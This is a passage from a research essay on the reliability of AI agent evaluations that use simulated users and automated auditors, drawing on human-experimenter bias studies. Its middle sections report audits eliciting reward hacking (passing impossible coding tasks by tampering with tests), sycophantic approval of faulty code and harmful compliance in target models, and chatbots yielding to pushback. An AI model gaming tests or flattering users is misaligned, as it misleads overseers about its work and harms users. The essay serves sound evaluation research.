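| *τ-Knowledge* | An error that can prevent even a correct agent from succeeding | 2% of 194 conversations |
| *AppWorld-UL* | A reply unlike what a person would give with the same information | 1.3% of 312 replies |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, so they don't establish steady progress. The two airline audits used different simulators, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and different checklists, and the longer checklist gave the higher rate. The last figure is a rate per reply rather than per conversation. If 1.3 percent of replies are wrong and errors occur independently, about 12 percent of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one error.

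The critical errors in the table make the target look worse, but other simulator mistakes make it look better. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, has a separate category for customer errors that improperly help the agent succeed. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated customers who took shortcuts, so that the database ended up correct even though the customer had not followed the intended goal or had disclosed information in the wrong way. It reports a rate of 64.7 percent for such false positives with the worst combination of simulation method and model. Auditors who read only the failed conversations will miss the errors that help the target.

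People who play customers make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorted failures on Barres and colleagues' benchmark by cause. The customer caused 21 percent of failures when people played the role, 29 percent when GPT-5.4 Mini played it with no special method for imitating users, and as many as 94 percent with one method that used a small Llama model. Leaving out failures caused by the customer or the test environment raised the agent's success rate by more than ten points, from 61 to 75 percent with human customers and from 70 to 81 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini.

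### When the target's manner causes the mistakes

A simulator's error rate also depends on the target, which makes it harder to correct for. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, where simulated customers had to work through a long series of bookings in a fixed order. A customer might try several trains, switch to a taxi if every train was full, and then ask for five car models in turn until one was available. A script determined which requests would succeed, so almost any departure from the plan was the simulator's error.

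In one experiment with Qwen3 235B as the customer, only the wording of the assistant's replies changed. The customer carried out 62.8 percent of 500 plans correctly when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and 92.8 percent when the assistant also repeated the details of the latest attempt. In one of the failures, the customer gave up on the taxi after trying three of the five car models and went on to the restaurant.

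Schlögl's wizard had a similar problem. She was inconsistent when she had to guess how far the participant had got because she couldn't hear it. The simulated customer stayed on track when the assistant's replies showed it how far it had got. An ordinary benchmark counts a failed task against the agent, so a terse agent could score worse than a talkative one that is no better at its job.

Teja and colleagues largely solved this by having the customer write notes before each message on its current task, what it had tried, how each attempt had turned out and what to do next. The customer's average success rate across five styles of assistant rose from 80.0 to 93.5 percent, and the standard deviation between styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0.

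The effect of the notes depended on what they recorded. In one version the customer listed the options it had tried and those that remained, but not whether the last attempt had worked. In about half of the conversations it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining options, and its success rate dropped to 35 percent. Repeating the whole goal before every message also did slightly worse than doing nothing, although a similar reminder had slowed persona drift. Even the full notes lowered the smallest model's success rate, from 25.2 to 16.8 percent, so a remedy that works for one simulator has to be tested again on others.

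### Why a fixed simulator is not enough

Researchers can make a simulated role more consistent between repeats by keeping the same prompt and model version and setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero but the simulated customer's to 1. GPT-4o solved more than 60 percent of retail tasks on average, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25 percent of them. Presumably much of that difference came from the simulated customer wording the same request differently. Barres and colleagues later set both temperatures to zero.

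Using the same simulator model lets another laboratory repeat a test and get nearly the same score, but that score still depends on which model the first laboratory chose. A study with one wizard has the same limitation. A different wizard might have produced different results, and the study has no data on differences between wizards.

Results can vary considerably with the model that plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) found a spread of 9 points between user models. In *AppWorld-UL*, the same agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5 with GPT-5 and 41.8 with GPT-5.5. The prompt can also change how severe a simulated condition is. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three versions of the prompt for a student with "moderate" ADHD produced average symptom ratings of 13.4, 15.9 and 17.6.

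### Estimating the uncertainty

Statisticians have a standard way of working out how much each source of variation adds. Suppose that m simulators each play the same s scenarios, r times each, with one target, and that researchers average all the scores. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

V = σ²ₘ/m + σ²ₛ/s + σ²ₘₛ/(ms) + σ²ᵣ/(msr)

Here σ²ₘ measures how much the average score varies between simulators, and σ²ₛ how much it varies between scenarios. σ²ₘₛ measures the variation from particular pairings of simulator and scenario, such as a simulator that is unusually bad at playing angry customers. σ²ᵣ is the variation that remains when the same simulator plays the same scenario again. The formula assumes that the simulators and scenarios are independent random draws from larger pools.

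More repeats shrink only the last term. More scenarios shrink every term except the first, which only more simulators can reduce.

In an invented example, the target's success rate varies between simulators with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A laboratory runs 10,000 conversations with one simulator, each with its own scenario. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so variation between scenarios and between repeats adds a standard error of at most 50/√10,000, or half a point, to the measured success rate. The choice of simulator adds the full 3 points, and running more conversations with the same simulator would not reduce that.

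Suppose the laboratory divides the same 10,000 conversations among four independent simulators, each playing the same 2,500 scenarios. The simulators' contribution falls to 3/√4, or 1.5 points. The smaller number of scenarios can contribute up to 1 point, so the total is at most √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 points. Halving the simulators' contribution again would take 16 simulators.

The laboratory with one simulator also cannot detect the problem, because it needs at least two simulators to estimate how much they differ. If it calculates a 95 percent margin of error from its conversations alone, it will report about plus or minus 1 point, when the correct margin is about plus or minus 6.

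Three points is a realistic figure. *AppWorld-UL* gives the standard deviation of its three scores as 2.2 and calls this minimal, but that calculation treats the three models as the only ones of interest. To estimate the spread across a wider pool of simulators, the usual method divides the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.7. This estimate is rough because it uses only three scores, and some of the difference between them may be chance variation between runs.

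If a simulator is equally lenient with every target, its leniency cancels out when researchers only compare two targets. But the effect of the assistant's wording shows that a simulator can be more lenient with some targets than with others, and that difference biases the comparison.

Two Japanese versions of Barres and colleagues' benchmark may be an example. They prompt the simulated customer differently, and *J-tau* (2026), which introduces one of them, links this to the different numbers of failures attributed to the customer. On the retail tasks in J-tau, gpt-oss-120b beats Kimi-K3 by 75.7 to 49.1, but in the other version Kimi-K3 wins by 69.0 to 62.9. The benchmarks probably differ in other ways too, so the prompts may not fully explain the different results.

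The calculation also overstates the benefit of using several models, because real simulators are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, and the three user models in *AppWorld-UL* all came from OpenAI. If two of the four simulators in the invented example always erred in the same way, the simulators' contribution would be 1.8 points instead of 1.5.

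Errors that all models share are worse, because averaging does not reduce them. Suppose every available model plays a customer who is too easy to please, which raises the target's success rate by 2 points. Adding simulators will then bring the average closer to a figure that is 2 points too high. Because all the simulators share the error, the laboratory can discover it only by comparing them with real customers.

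## Bias from what the operator knows and expects

Expectancy bias occurs when what an operator knows or expects about a result distorts it. It can affect even a perfectly consistent operator, and operators who have all been told what result to expect may all make the same error. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, compare systematic errors of this kind to a grocer's always weighing grapes with a thumb on the scale.

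If the wizard running the pretend ticket machine believes that older customers will find it confusing, she may phrase its confirmations to them a little more helpfully. If she always does this, another week of sessions will have the same bias, and a study of how age affects use of the machine will partly measure the effect of her belief.

### What experimenters' expectations can change

In a 1963 experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode, students acting as experimenters showed people 20 photographs of faces. The participants rated each face from -10 (extreme failure in life) to +10 (extreme success). The photographs had averaged about zero in a large earlier trial. Rosenthal and Fode told some experimenters to expect an average of -5 and others +5. The ratings leaned towards the figure each experimenter expected, although all the experimenters read out the same instructions.

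*From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021) describes the dispute that followed. The psychologist T. X. Barber and several others repeated the experiment and mostly found no significant effect. Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and that the pooled results still pointed to an effect, though probably a smaller one.

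Rosenthal's later figures suggest how both sides could have been right. Rosnow and Rosenthal summarise 345 studies of expectancy in eight research areas. In person perception, the area closest to the photograph task, only 27 percent of results were significant in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, which a small study can easily miss. Across the eight areas, the average ranged from 0.14 in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in animal learning.

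Rosenthal was summarising a field he had founded, so evidence from other researchers is useful. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* compared 83 pairs of similar experiments. In only one experiment of each pair were the observers blind, meaning that they did not know which group they were looking at. The experiment without blinding reported the larger effect in 53 pairs, or 63 percent.

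An experimenter's expectations can change what participants do, or only how the experimenter records it. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, measured these two effects separately. They were trying to repeat a famous finding that people walk more slowly after solving a puzzle containing words about old age. Ten experimenters each tested five people. In an hour-long briefing, half were told that the words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed them up. Each experimenter used a stopwatch to time participants walking down a corridor, and hidden infrared sensors timed them too.

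| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Words about old age | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

People actually walked more slowly after the words about old age when experimenters expected them to. When experimenters expected faster walking, the words made no real difference to walking speed, but the stopwatch timings still showed one. In a Petri audit, the auditor could cause the first kind of error by steering the target, and the judge could cause the second by misreading what the target did.

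This experiment was small, but a larger one by the same team supports its result. The larger experiment had 120 participants, the experimenters did not know who had received which words, and the words had no effect on walking speed. Experimenters followed a strict script in both experiments, so a script alone did not stop their expectations from affecting the results.

### Conversation partners who know too much

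Psychologists who study dialogue often use confederates, people who act for the experimenter while posing as ordinary participants. Kuhlen and Brennan (2012), in *Language in dialogue*, treat the wizard as similar to a confederate and set out four concerns about using confederates.

A biased confederate knows what the study predicts and gives it away through a nod, a pause or a tone of voice. A covert confederate's disguise may also fail, though this seems to matter less in studies of ordinary conversation than researchers feared. In one experiment that offered money for a correct guess, 47 percent of participants said their partner was a confederate, but their data showed the same pattern as the other participants' data.

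Kuhlen and Brennan worry more about the know-it-all confederate, who knows more than the role justifies. Their main example is a 1987 study by Brown and Dell, in which participants retold short stories to a listener. In one kind of story, a character stabs someone with either a knife or an ice pick. Some listeners had a picture that showed the weapon. Brown and Dell expected speakers who took their listener into account to mention an ice pick more often to someone without the picture. The speakers did not, so Brown and Dell concluded that people plan what they say mostly for their own convenience.

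But the listeners were two confederates who heard the same stories across 80 sessions, and by the end they surely knew the stories better than the speakers did. In 2002 Lockridge and Brennan ran almost the same experiment with listeners who were new to the stories. This time speakers did mention the unusual weapon more often, and earlier in the sentence, when the listener could not see it. Kuhlen and Brennan suspect that the confederates' reactions had shown the speakers that their listeners needed no help. Nobody measured those reactions, so this is an inference, but it fits the difference between the two results well.

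A language model can start a conversation knowing too much, even though it doesn't remember the previous 79. Petri's auditor invents a company, writes its emails and then plays the employee who asks what the emails contain. If it rewinds the conversation, it also knows how the target answered the first time. The problem is probably worst in tests of how well a target explains something. A model playing a user who asks how income tax works already knows the answer, so it may not notice that the target has left out a step.

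The fourth concern is that a confederate's scripted lines may not fit what the other person has just said, although a script can stop the confederate from giving away the hypothesis. In survey interviews, for example, people understand questions more accurately when the interviewer may depart from the script to clarify them. Kuhlen and Brennan therefore recommend scripting only the critical moments. They also want researchers to report what their confederates knew and how often they took part. Riek likewise asked whether the wizard knew the hypothesis.

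### Giving Petri's auditor more information

The rise in reward-hacking scores from 1.7 to 6.1 mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in which Slater and colleagues varied what Petri's auditor knew. They looked at three behaviours in coding agents:

- harmful compliance, or carrying out harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks
- reward hacking
- sycophancy, which here meant approving a faulty code change when the user pressed for it

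GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each of the four auditor-target pairs ran 20 audits of up to 60 turns for each behaviour and each set of materials. Three other models scored the results, and Slater and colleagues averaged the scores.

Some auditors received only a description of the behaviour and the setting. Others could also browse the code of a real open-source tool for inspiration. The tool checks database scripts for security problems. A third group could read transcripts of the same target on a related benchmark, a count of how often the target had shown the behaviour there, and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark.

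The extra material made a large difference to reward hacking, shown here as average scores out of 10:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues summarised these differences as odds ratios, which compare the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale with and without the extra material. Across the four pairs, the ratio was 24.7 for the transcripts (95 percent confidence interval 12.4 to 49.2) and 0.28 for the codebase (0.15 to 0.52). If half of the audits scored above 5 without the extra material, about 96 percent would score above 5 with the transcripts and about 22 percent with the codebase. The two pairs with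 GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor already scored so low that the codebase had little room to lower their scores.

Neither material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For sycophancy, the pooled odds ratios were 0.85 for the codebase and 1.55 for the transcripts, and chance could explain both. For harmful compliance, they were 0.44 and 1.00, and the codebase's apparent effect was not statistically significant after correcting for testing two materials. Slater and colleagues could analyse harmful compliance only for the two pairs with Grok as auditor, because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked the harmful compliance audits as a possible cybersecurity risk except when the auditor had the codebase. With 20 audits per cell, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

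Two follow-up experiments on reward hacking make the transcripts' large effect look less impressive. In the first, auditors received the benchmark's abstract but no transcripts, and scores still rose by most of the original amount. The transcripts added a little more, mainly when Grok was the target. Slater and colleagues treated this experiment as exploratory and did not calculate an odds ratio for it.

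In the second, they used instructions that Connor Kissane and colleagues wrote at Anthropic, which describe reward hacking in different words. With these instructions, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. When Slater and colleagues scored the same audits with Kissane's yes-or-no question instead of the 10-point scale, none of the differences was significant.

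### A biased auditor or a better search?

Even the auditors given nothing extra knew the hypothesis, because their instructions named the behaviour and told them to elicit it. Comparing them with auditors that had read the abstract is therefore not like comparing wizards who don't know the hypothesis with wizards who do. To copy Rosenthal and Fode's experiment, Slater and colleagues would have had to give every auditor the same material, then tell half of them that the target often cheats and the other half that it rarely does.

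The transcripts came close to this, since they included a count of how often the target had cheated before. But the abstract contains no information about the target, so expectations about that target cannot explain most of the rise. The abstract does describe shortcuts as a serious risk in language models generally, which may have led the auditor to expect more cheating from any model. The experiment cannot rule this out.

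The abstract also explains how to make a coding task impossible by writing tests that contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. An auditor without this idea may set a task that a good programmer could finish honestly, and a capable target would have no reason to cheat. Counting the impossible tasks in each condition would show whether this difference explains the rise. If it does, the better-informed auditor was just better at searching for the failure.

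A better search helps a developer who wants to know whether a target ever cheats. Without extra material, GPT-5.6 Sol found little reward hacking in Grok 4.5, and a developer who stopped there would have missed a real weakness. The auditor's expectations also matter less here, because a reader can check the transcript to see whether the target tampered with the tests.

Estimating how often the target cheats in real use is harder. In the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, an auditor that sets impossible tasks estimates f, the failure rate on those tasks. The developer still needs p, the share of real coding jobs that are impossible, and cannot get it by briefing the auditor differently. The lower score of 1.7 is no better an estimate of cheating in real use, because it depends on which tasks the auditor happened to invent.

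Researchers comparing targets need to brief the auditor the same way for each. Suppose one laboratory has GPT-5.6 Sol audit DeepSeek with the transcripts and abstract, and another has it audit Grok with nothing extra. Their scores of 4.8 and 1.7 would make DeepSeek look much worse. But with nothing extra, the two targets tie at 1.7, and when the auditor has transcripts for both, Grok scores higher.

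The same briefing may affect two targets differently. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy without any extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok scored 3.4. When it was given the codebase, DeepSeek fell to 4.1 and Grok rose to 5.0. Grok's move above DeepSeek could be due to chance, but each model's score changed by more than chance alone would usually produce. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditor models in a pilot study first, and it makes sense to try several briefings too.

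### Separating the writer, the player and the judge

In 1904 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst investigated Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans became less accurate when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. Blinding guards against such effects by withholding information that the people running a study might pass on or let influence their scoring.

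Rosnow and Rosenthal suggested in 1997 that computers might one day make the experimenter's presence unnecessary, which would remove an important way of conveying expectations. In the photograph experiments, a screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect, and in another study, tape recordings of the experimenters' voices were enough to convey what they expected. A language model that communicates by text has no face or voice to reveal its expectations. But Petri's auditor is given the hypothesis in its instructions, and this can influence the tasks it sets and the words it chooses. However, those words stay in the transcript, where a reader can look for signs of steering.

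An auditor can't elicit reward hacking without knowing what reward hacking is. However, Petri gives the auditor two jobs, inventing the scenario and playing the user, and only the first requires this knowledge. Evaluators could divide the work among three models:

| Role | Needs to know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | The behaviour to test and the setting | Which target will face the scenario |
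| Player | The user's goal, circumstances and manner | The behaviour under test and the expected result |
| Judge | The scoring rules and the conversation | The target's name and the writer's expectations |

To test for reward hacking, the writer could prepare a project in which one test contradicts the specification, and tell the player only that she manages the project and needs it finished by Friday. The simulated customers in τ-bench already get a similar brief, which describes what they want but not how the agent is likely to fail.

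A blind player is worse at finding failures because it has no information about which of the target's replies are worth pursuing. To compensate, evaluators can first have an informed auditor search for a scenario in which the target fails, then have blind players run that scenario many times. If the target no longer fails with the blind players, the original failure probably depended on the auditor's steering.

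Blinding can also fail. Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that participants' behaviour may reveal which treatment they received, and Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the word puzzle was enough to tell the groups apart. A player may infer the purpose of a test from an impossible task and a tight deadline, and a target may reveal its identity by mentioning its name. A human wizard who works out the hypothesis will know it for the rest of the study, but a model that infers it in one conversation starts the next without that information.

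The judge is the easiest of the three to blind, because evaluators can remove names from a transcript before the judge reads it. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) shows why this is worth doing. It describes an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored the behaviour of pigs in two videos, one supposedly of ordinary pigs and the other of pigs bred to be sociable. Both videos showed the same footage, with one copy mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The students counted more friendly interactions and fewer hostile ones when they believed the pigs were the sociable kind. Evaluators can test a judge for the same bias by giving it one transcript under two model names.

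If blinding is impossible, researchers can measure how much expectations affect the results. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment by J. R. Burnham in which 23 experimenters each ran one rat through a maze. About half of the rats had lost part of their brain, and the others had undergone sham surgery that left the brain intact. Burnham gave the experimenters correct labels for some rats in each group and incorrect labels for the others. Intact rats scored 58.3 when labelled correctly and 48.2 when labelled as brain-damaged. Brain-damaged rats scored 46.5 when labelled correctly and 49.0 when labelled as intact. Overall, the label had a somewhat larger effect than the surgery, although 23 rats are too few to be sure which effect was larger.

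The same design would suit an automated audit. Researchers could take two targets and, for each one, tell the auditor in half of the audits that the target has a clean record and in the other half that it has cheated frequently. If a target's scores changed with the description, the auditor's expectations would be affecting the result. Burnham had to deceive his experimenters and could hardly have done so again once they knew, but a single auditor model can work under both descriptions without remembering the other.

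Rosnow and Rosenthal also recommend using many experimenters, partly because different experimenters' expectations tend to cancel out. But auditors that all receive the same description are likely to share the expectation it creates.

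## How simulated users differ from real ones, and how to correct for it

A simulator has low fidelity if it behaves unlike the people it stands for, which can happen even when it is consistent, follows its brief and has no information about the hypothesis. The model being tested won't necessarily detect low fidelity. For example, it might easily mistake a simulated customer for a real one, even if the simulated customer is more patient than any real customer.

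Researchers can check simulated users against real ones by asking some real people to do the same tasks and comparing the results. This was not possible for many of the machines that wizards imitated, because those machines did not exist yet.

### Matching a crowd and matching a person

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of fidelity. Population-level fidelity means simulated users as a group behave like real users as a group. Trace-level fidelity means each simulated conversation preserves the goal, constraints and character of one particular user.

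Suppose half of real customers give their order number straight away and half wait until someone asks. A simulator that gives it straight away in half of its conversations matches the overall rate, but it may give the number early when simulating exactly those customers who would have waited.

Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4IA-Bench*, looked at individual users. They collected 160 real sessions from CORE, a search engine for academic papers, and hid the last query in some of them. Simulators made ten guesses at the missing query. The researchers measured how similar the guesses were to the real query in meaning, and how much their top ten search results overlapped.

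This kind of comparison works only while the target's replies match those in the original conversation. When a simulated user talks to a new target, the replies differ, and no record shows how the real user would have answered them.

Researchers have proposed many indirect measures to get around this, and Zhou and colleagues tested some of them by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. They started from real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator played each user with a newly assigned agent, first normally and then with one of ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal, dropping the user's requirements or going easy on one particular agent. A useful measure should give the faulty versions lower scores than the normal one.

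Sets of measures adapted from three earlier studies caught six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed the favouritism and gave higher combined scores to simulators that approved broken work than to normal ones. Zhou and colleagues' own set caught all ten, but they designed both the measures and the faults, so this is weak evidence that the set would catch faults they didn't think of.

They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents did not have the highest fidelity at either level, so a laboratory might sensibly use one simulator to rank targets and another to predict how users will fare.

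### Errors that simulators share

Running more simulators does not remove an error that they all share. If that error is b, and the simulators' own errors are independent with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then the average of m simulators will typically miss the result with real people by

√(b² + σ²/m)

Averaging results from more simulators reduces the effect of their individual errors but not the error they all share. Suppose an agent succeeds with 64 percent of real customers, every simulator overstates this rate by 8 points, and the simulators' individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. One simulator's estimate will typically be off by 8.9 points, the average of four by 8.2, and the average of sixteen by 8.1. The sixteen results would also cluster around 72 percent, which could make the wrong answer look well supported.

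Simulators are likely to share errors because most are models that developers trained to be helpful assistants and evaluators then told to act as users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that such models write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) adds that they have more knowledge than the people they play. Measuring the size and direction of the shared error requires comparing simulators with real people.

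### People in the customer's seat

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared real and simulated users on all 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant read the brief that a simulated customer would normally receive and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers collected three human conversations for each task, then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

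In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, gave the name and postcode, and apologised for not remembering the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the human customer took eight.

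The same differences appear in the averages. The last column of this table shows the study's similarity score, worked out from the two percentages beside it:

| Share of customer messages that… | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to a different approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

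For any one behaviour, the similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. Identical figures score 100. The researchers averaged scores like these within four areas: communication style, how customers release information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors.

The User-Sim Index is the average of these four scores and two others. One reflects how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The other reflects how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0 out of 100. Its reactions to errors scored 87.6, but its communication style scored 45.1. When the researchers compared groups of people with each other in the same way, the index was about 93.

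The index doesn't show whether a simulator makes the agent's job easier or harder, because it gives the same score to one that is twice as polite as people and one that is half as polite. Another weakness is that it relies mostly on averages across conversations. Zhou and colleagues tried using such measures to filter out simulators that favoured one agent. When they set each measure's cut-off to let through just 5 percent of the biased sets of conversations, the Sim2Real measures, the best of the older ones, kept only 10 percent of the unbiased sets.

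The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers. With most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, it completed more, up to 77.8 percent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* calls this an "easy mode" because the simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs, go along with its mistakes and rarely show frustration.

The figure of 63.6 percent is also an imperfect measure of customers' experience. The human customers said the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the cases the benchmark marked as failures. They were also playing a part. Someone who really wants $200 back may check the agent's work more carefully than someone paid to pretend, or may lose patience sooner. The study therefore shows that simulators inflate the benchmark's score compared with people doing the same exercise, but it can't show how far either score is from the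 one the agent would get in a real shop.

The gap between simulated and real users may differ outside customer service, including in safety tests. But the same polite tendencies could make a chatbot look safer than it is. Mock and colleagues scripted a simulated teenager to push back, and the pushback made chatbots give in more often. Without that script, the simulator would probably push back less than some teenagers do and miss some of those failures.

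Prompting a simulator to be less agreeable can make it more like real users in some ways and less like them in others. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5 Mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human figure of 11 percent, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human figure of 6 percent. Emotional language became rarer even though the prompt had requested it, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but finding it would require human conversations to compare against.

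### Four countries and two dialects

The participants in that study all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. *Lost in Simulation* also recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o, and each participant tried four of 18 tasks from τ-bench's retail section.

Before involving people, Seshadri and her co-authors tested four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 9-point spread mentioned earlier. Both models come from the same developer, so using one company's models doesn't guarantee similar results. The newer model's training data may also have included the benchmark's tasks, which would make it an unusually well-informed customer.

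To choose the 18 tasks, they had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each retail task. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, from no successes in five attempts to five out of five, and took three tasks from each level. They then calculated a calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. If the two success rates were equal at every level, E would be zero.

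Averaged over the six levels, the simulated success rate is 50 percent, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. With participants in the United States, the agent's rate was 45.2 percent and the calibration error was 15.1 points. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success with people | Calibration error |
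|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. In the United States, the agent succeeded at 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference was significant when the researchers combined all ages and controlled for education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group.

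The study kept only white participants in the first group and only Black participants in the second, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a simulated success rate of 50 percent would be almost exactly right for one group and more than 10 points too high for the other. A developer looking only at the simulated figure would not see that the agent served the second group worse.

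Even for speakers of Standard American English, the calibration error was 11.7 points. The simulator's results were too optimistic on some tasks and too pessimistic on others, so the errors nearly cancelled in the average. With a different mix of tasks, the same simulator's average could have been much less accurate.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite expressions, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The researchers re-sorted the tasks by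 difficulty after each prompt change, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level after the politeness prompt, so some of the differences in error may come from the re-sorting.

Simulated customers also gave a different picture of why tasks failed. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. It blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people, who more often misunderstood the brief or followed only part of it. *CUEing User Simulators*, which used a newer benchmark, blamed human customers for a much smaller share of failures, so the exact split depends on the tasks and the agent. Still, a developer who studied only the simulated failures in *Lost in Simulation* could conclude that the agent mainly needed to execute requests more accurately, and overlook how badly it coped with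 confused customers.

### Why hard tasks seem to reverse the error

*Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated customers make the agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks. Much of the apparent conflict with the "easy mode" result comes from how the study defined difficulty.

The hardest tasks were those in which GPT-4o failed all five times with a simulated customer. The simulated success rate at that level is zero by definition, so the agent's success rate with real people can only match or exceed it. The agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of its attempts with people in the United States, so the simulator counts as having greatly underestimated its success. At the easiest level, the simulated rate is 100 percent by definition, and the rate with people can't be higher.

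Chance makes this problem worse. If an agent would succeed on a task 20 percent of the time with a simulated customer, it has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some of the "0 percent" tasks were probably like this, and the agent would have succeeded more often on them with the simulator if the researchers had run them again. This is regression to the mean, which affects any group selected for extreme results.

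Some of the underestimate may still be real. A simulated customer might misread a particular brief every time, even though most people understand it. The researchers could check this by comparing people with a fresh set of simulated conversations on the same 18 tasks. Sorting the tasks by people's success rate instead would create the opposite bias, because the simulator could only overestimate success on tasks that no person completed.

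*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports its "easy mode" as an average over all tasks. It also calculates a calibration error by difficulty, but from absolute differences, which show the size of the gap but not its direction. In both studies, the agent's average success rate was higher with simulated customers than with people. The studies also agree on tasks where the simulated success rate was away from the extremes. On tasks where that rate was 60 percent, the agent succeeded with 39.0 percent of American participants.

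It is therefore safer to assume that simulators are usually too lenient in customer service, by an amount that varies with the task and the user. Evaluators should not assume that simulators are harsh on difficult tasks and lenient on the rest.

### Simulated decisions about security and privacy

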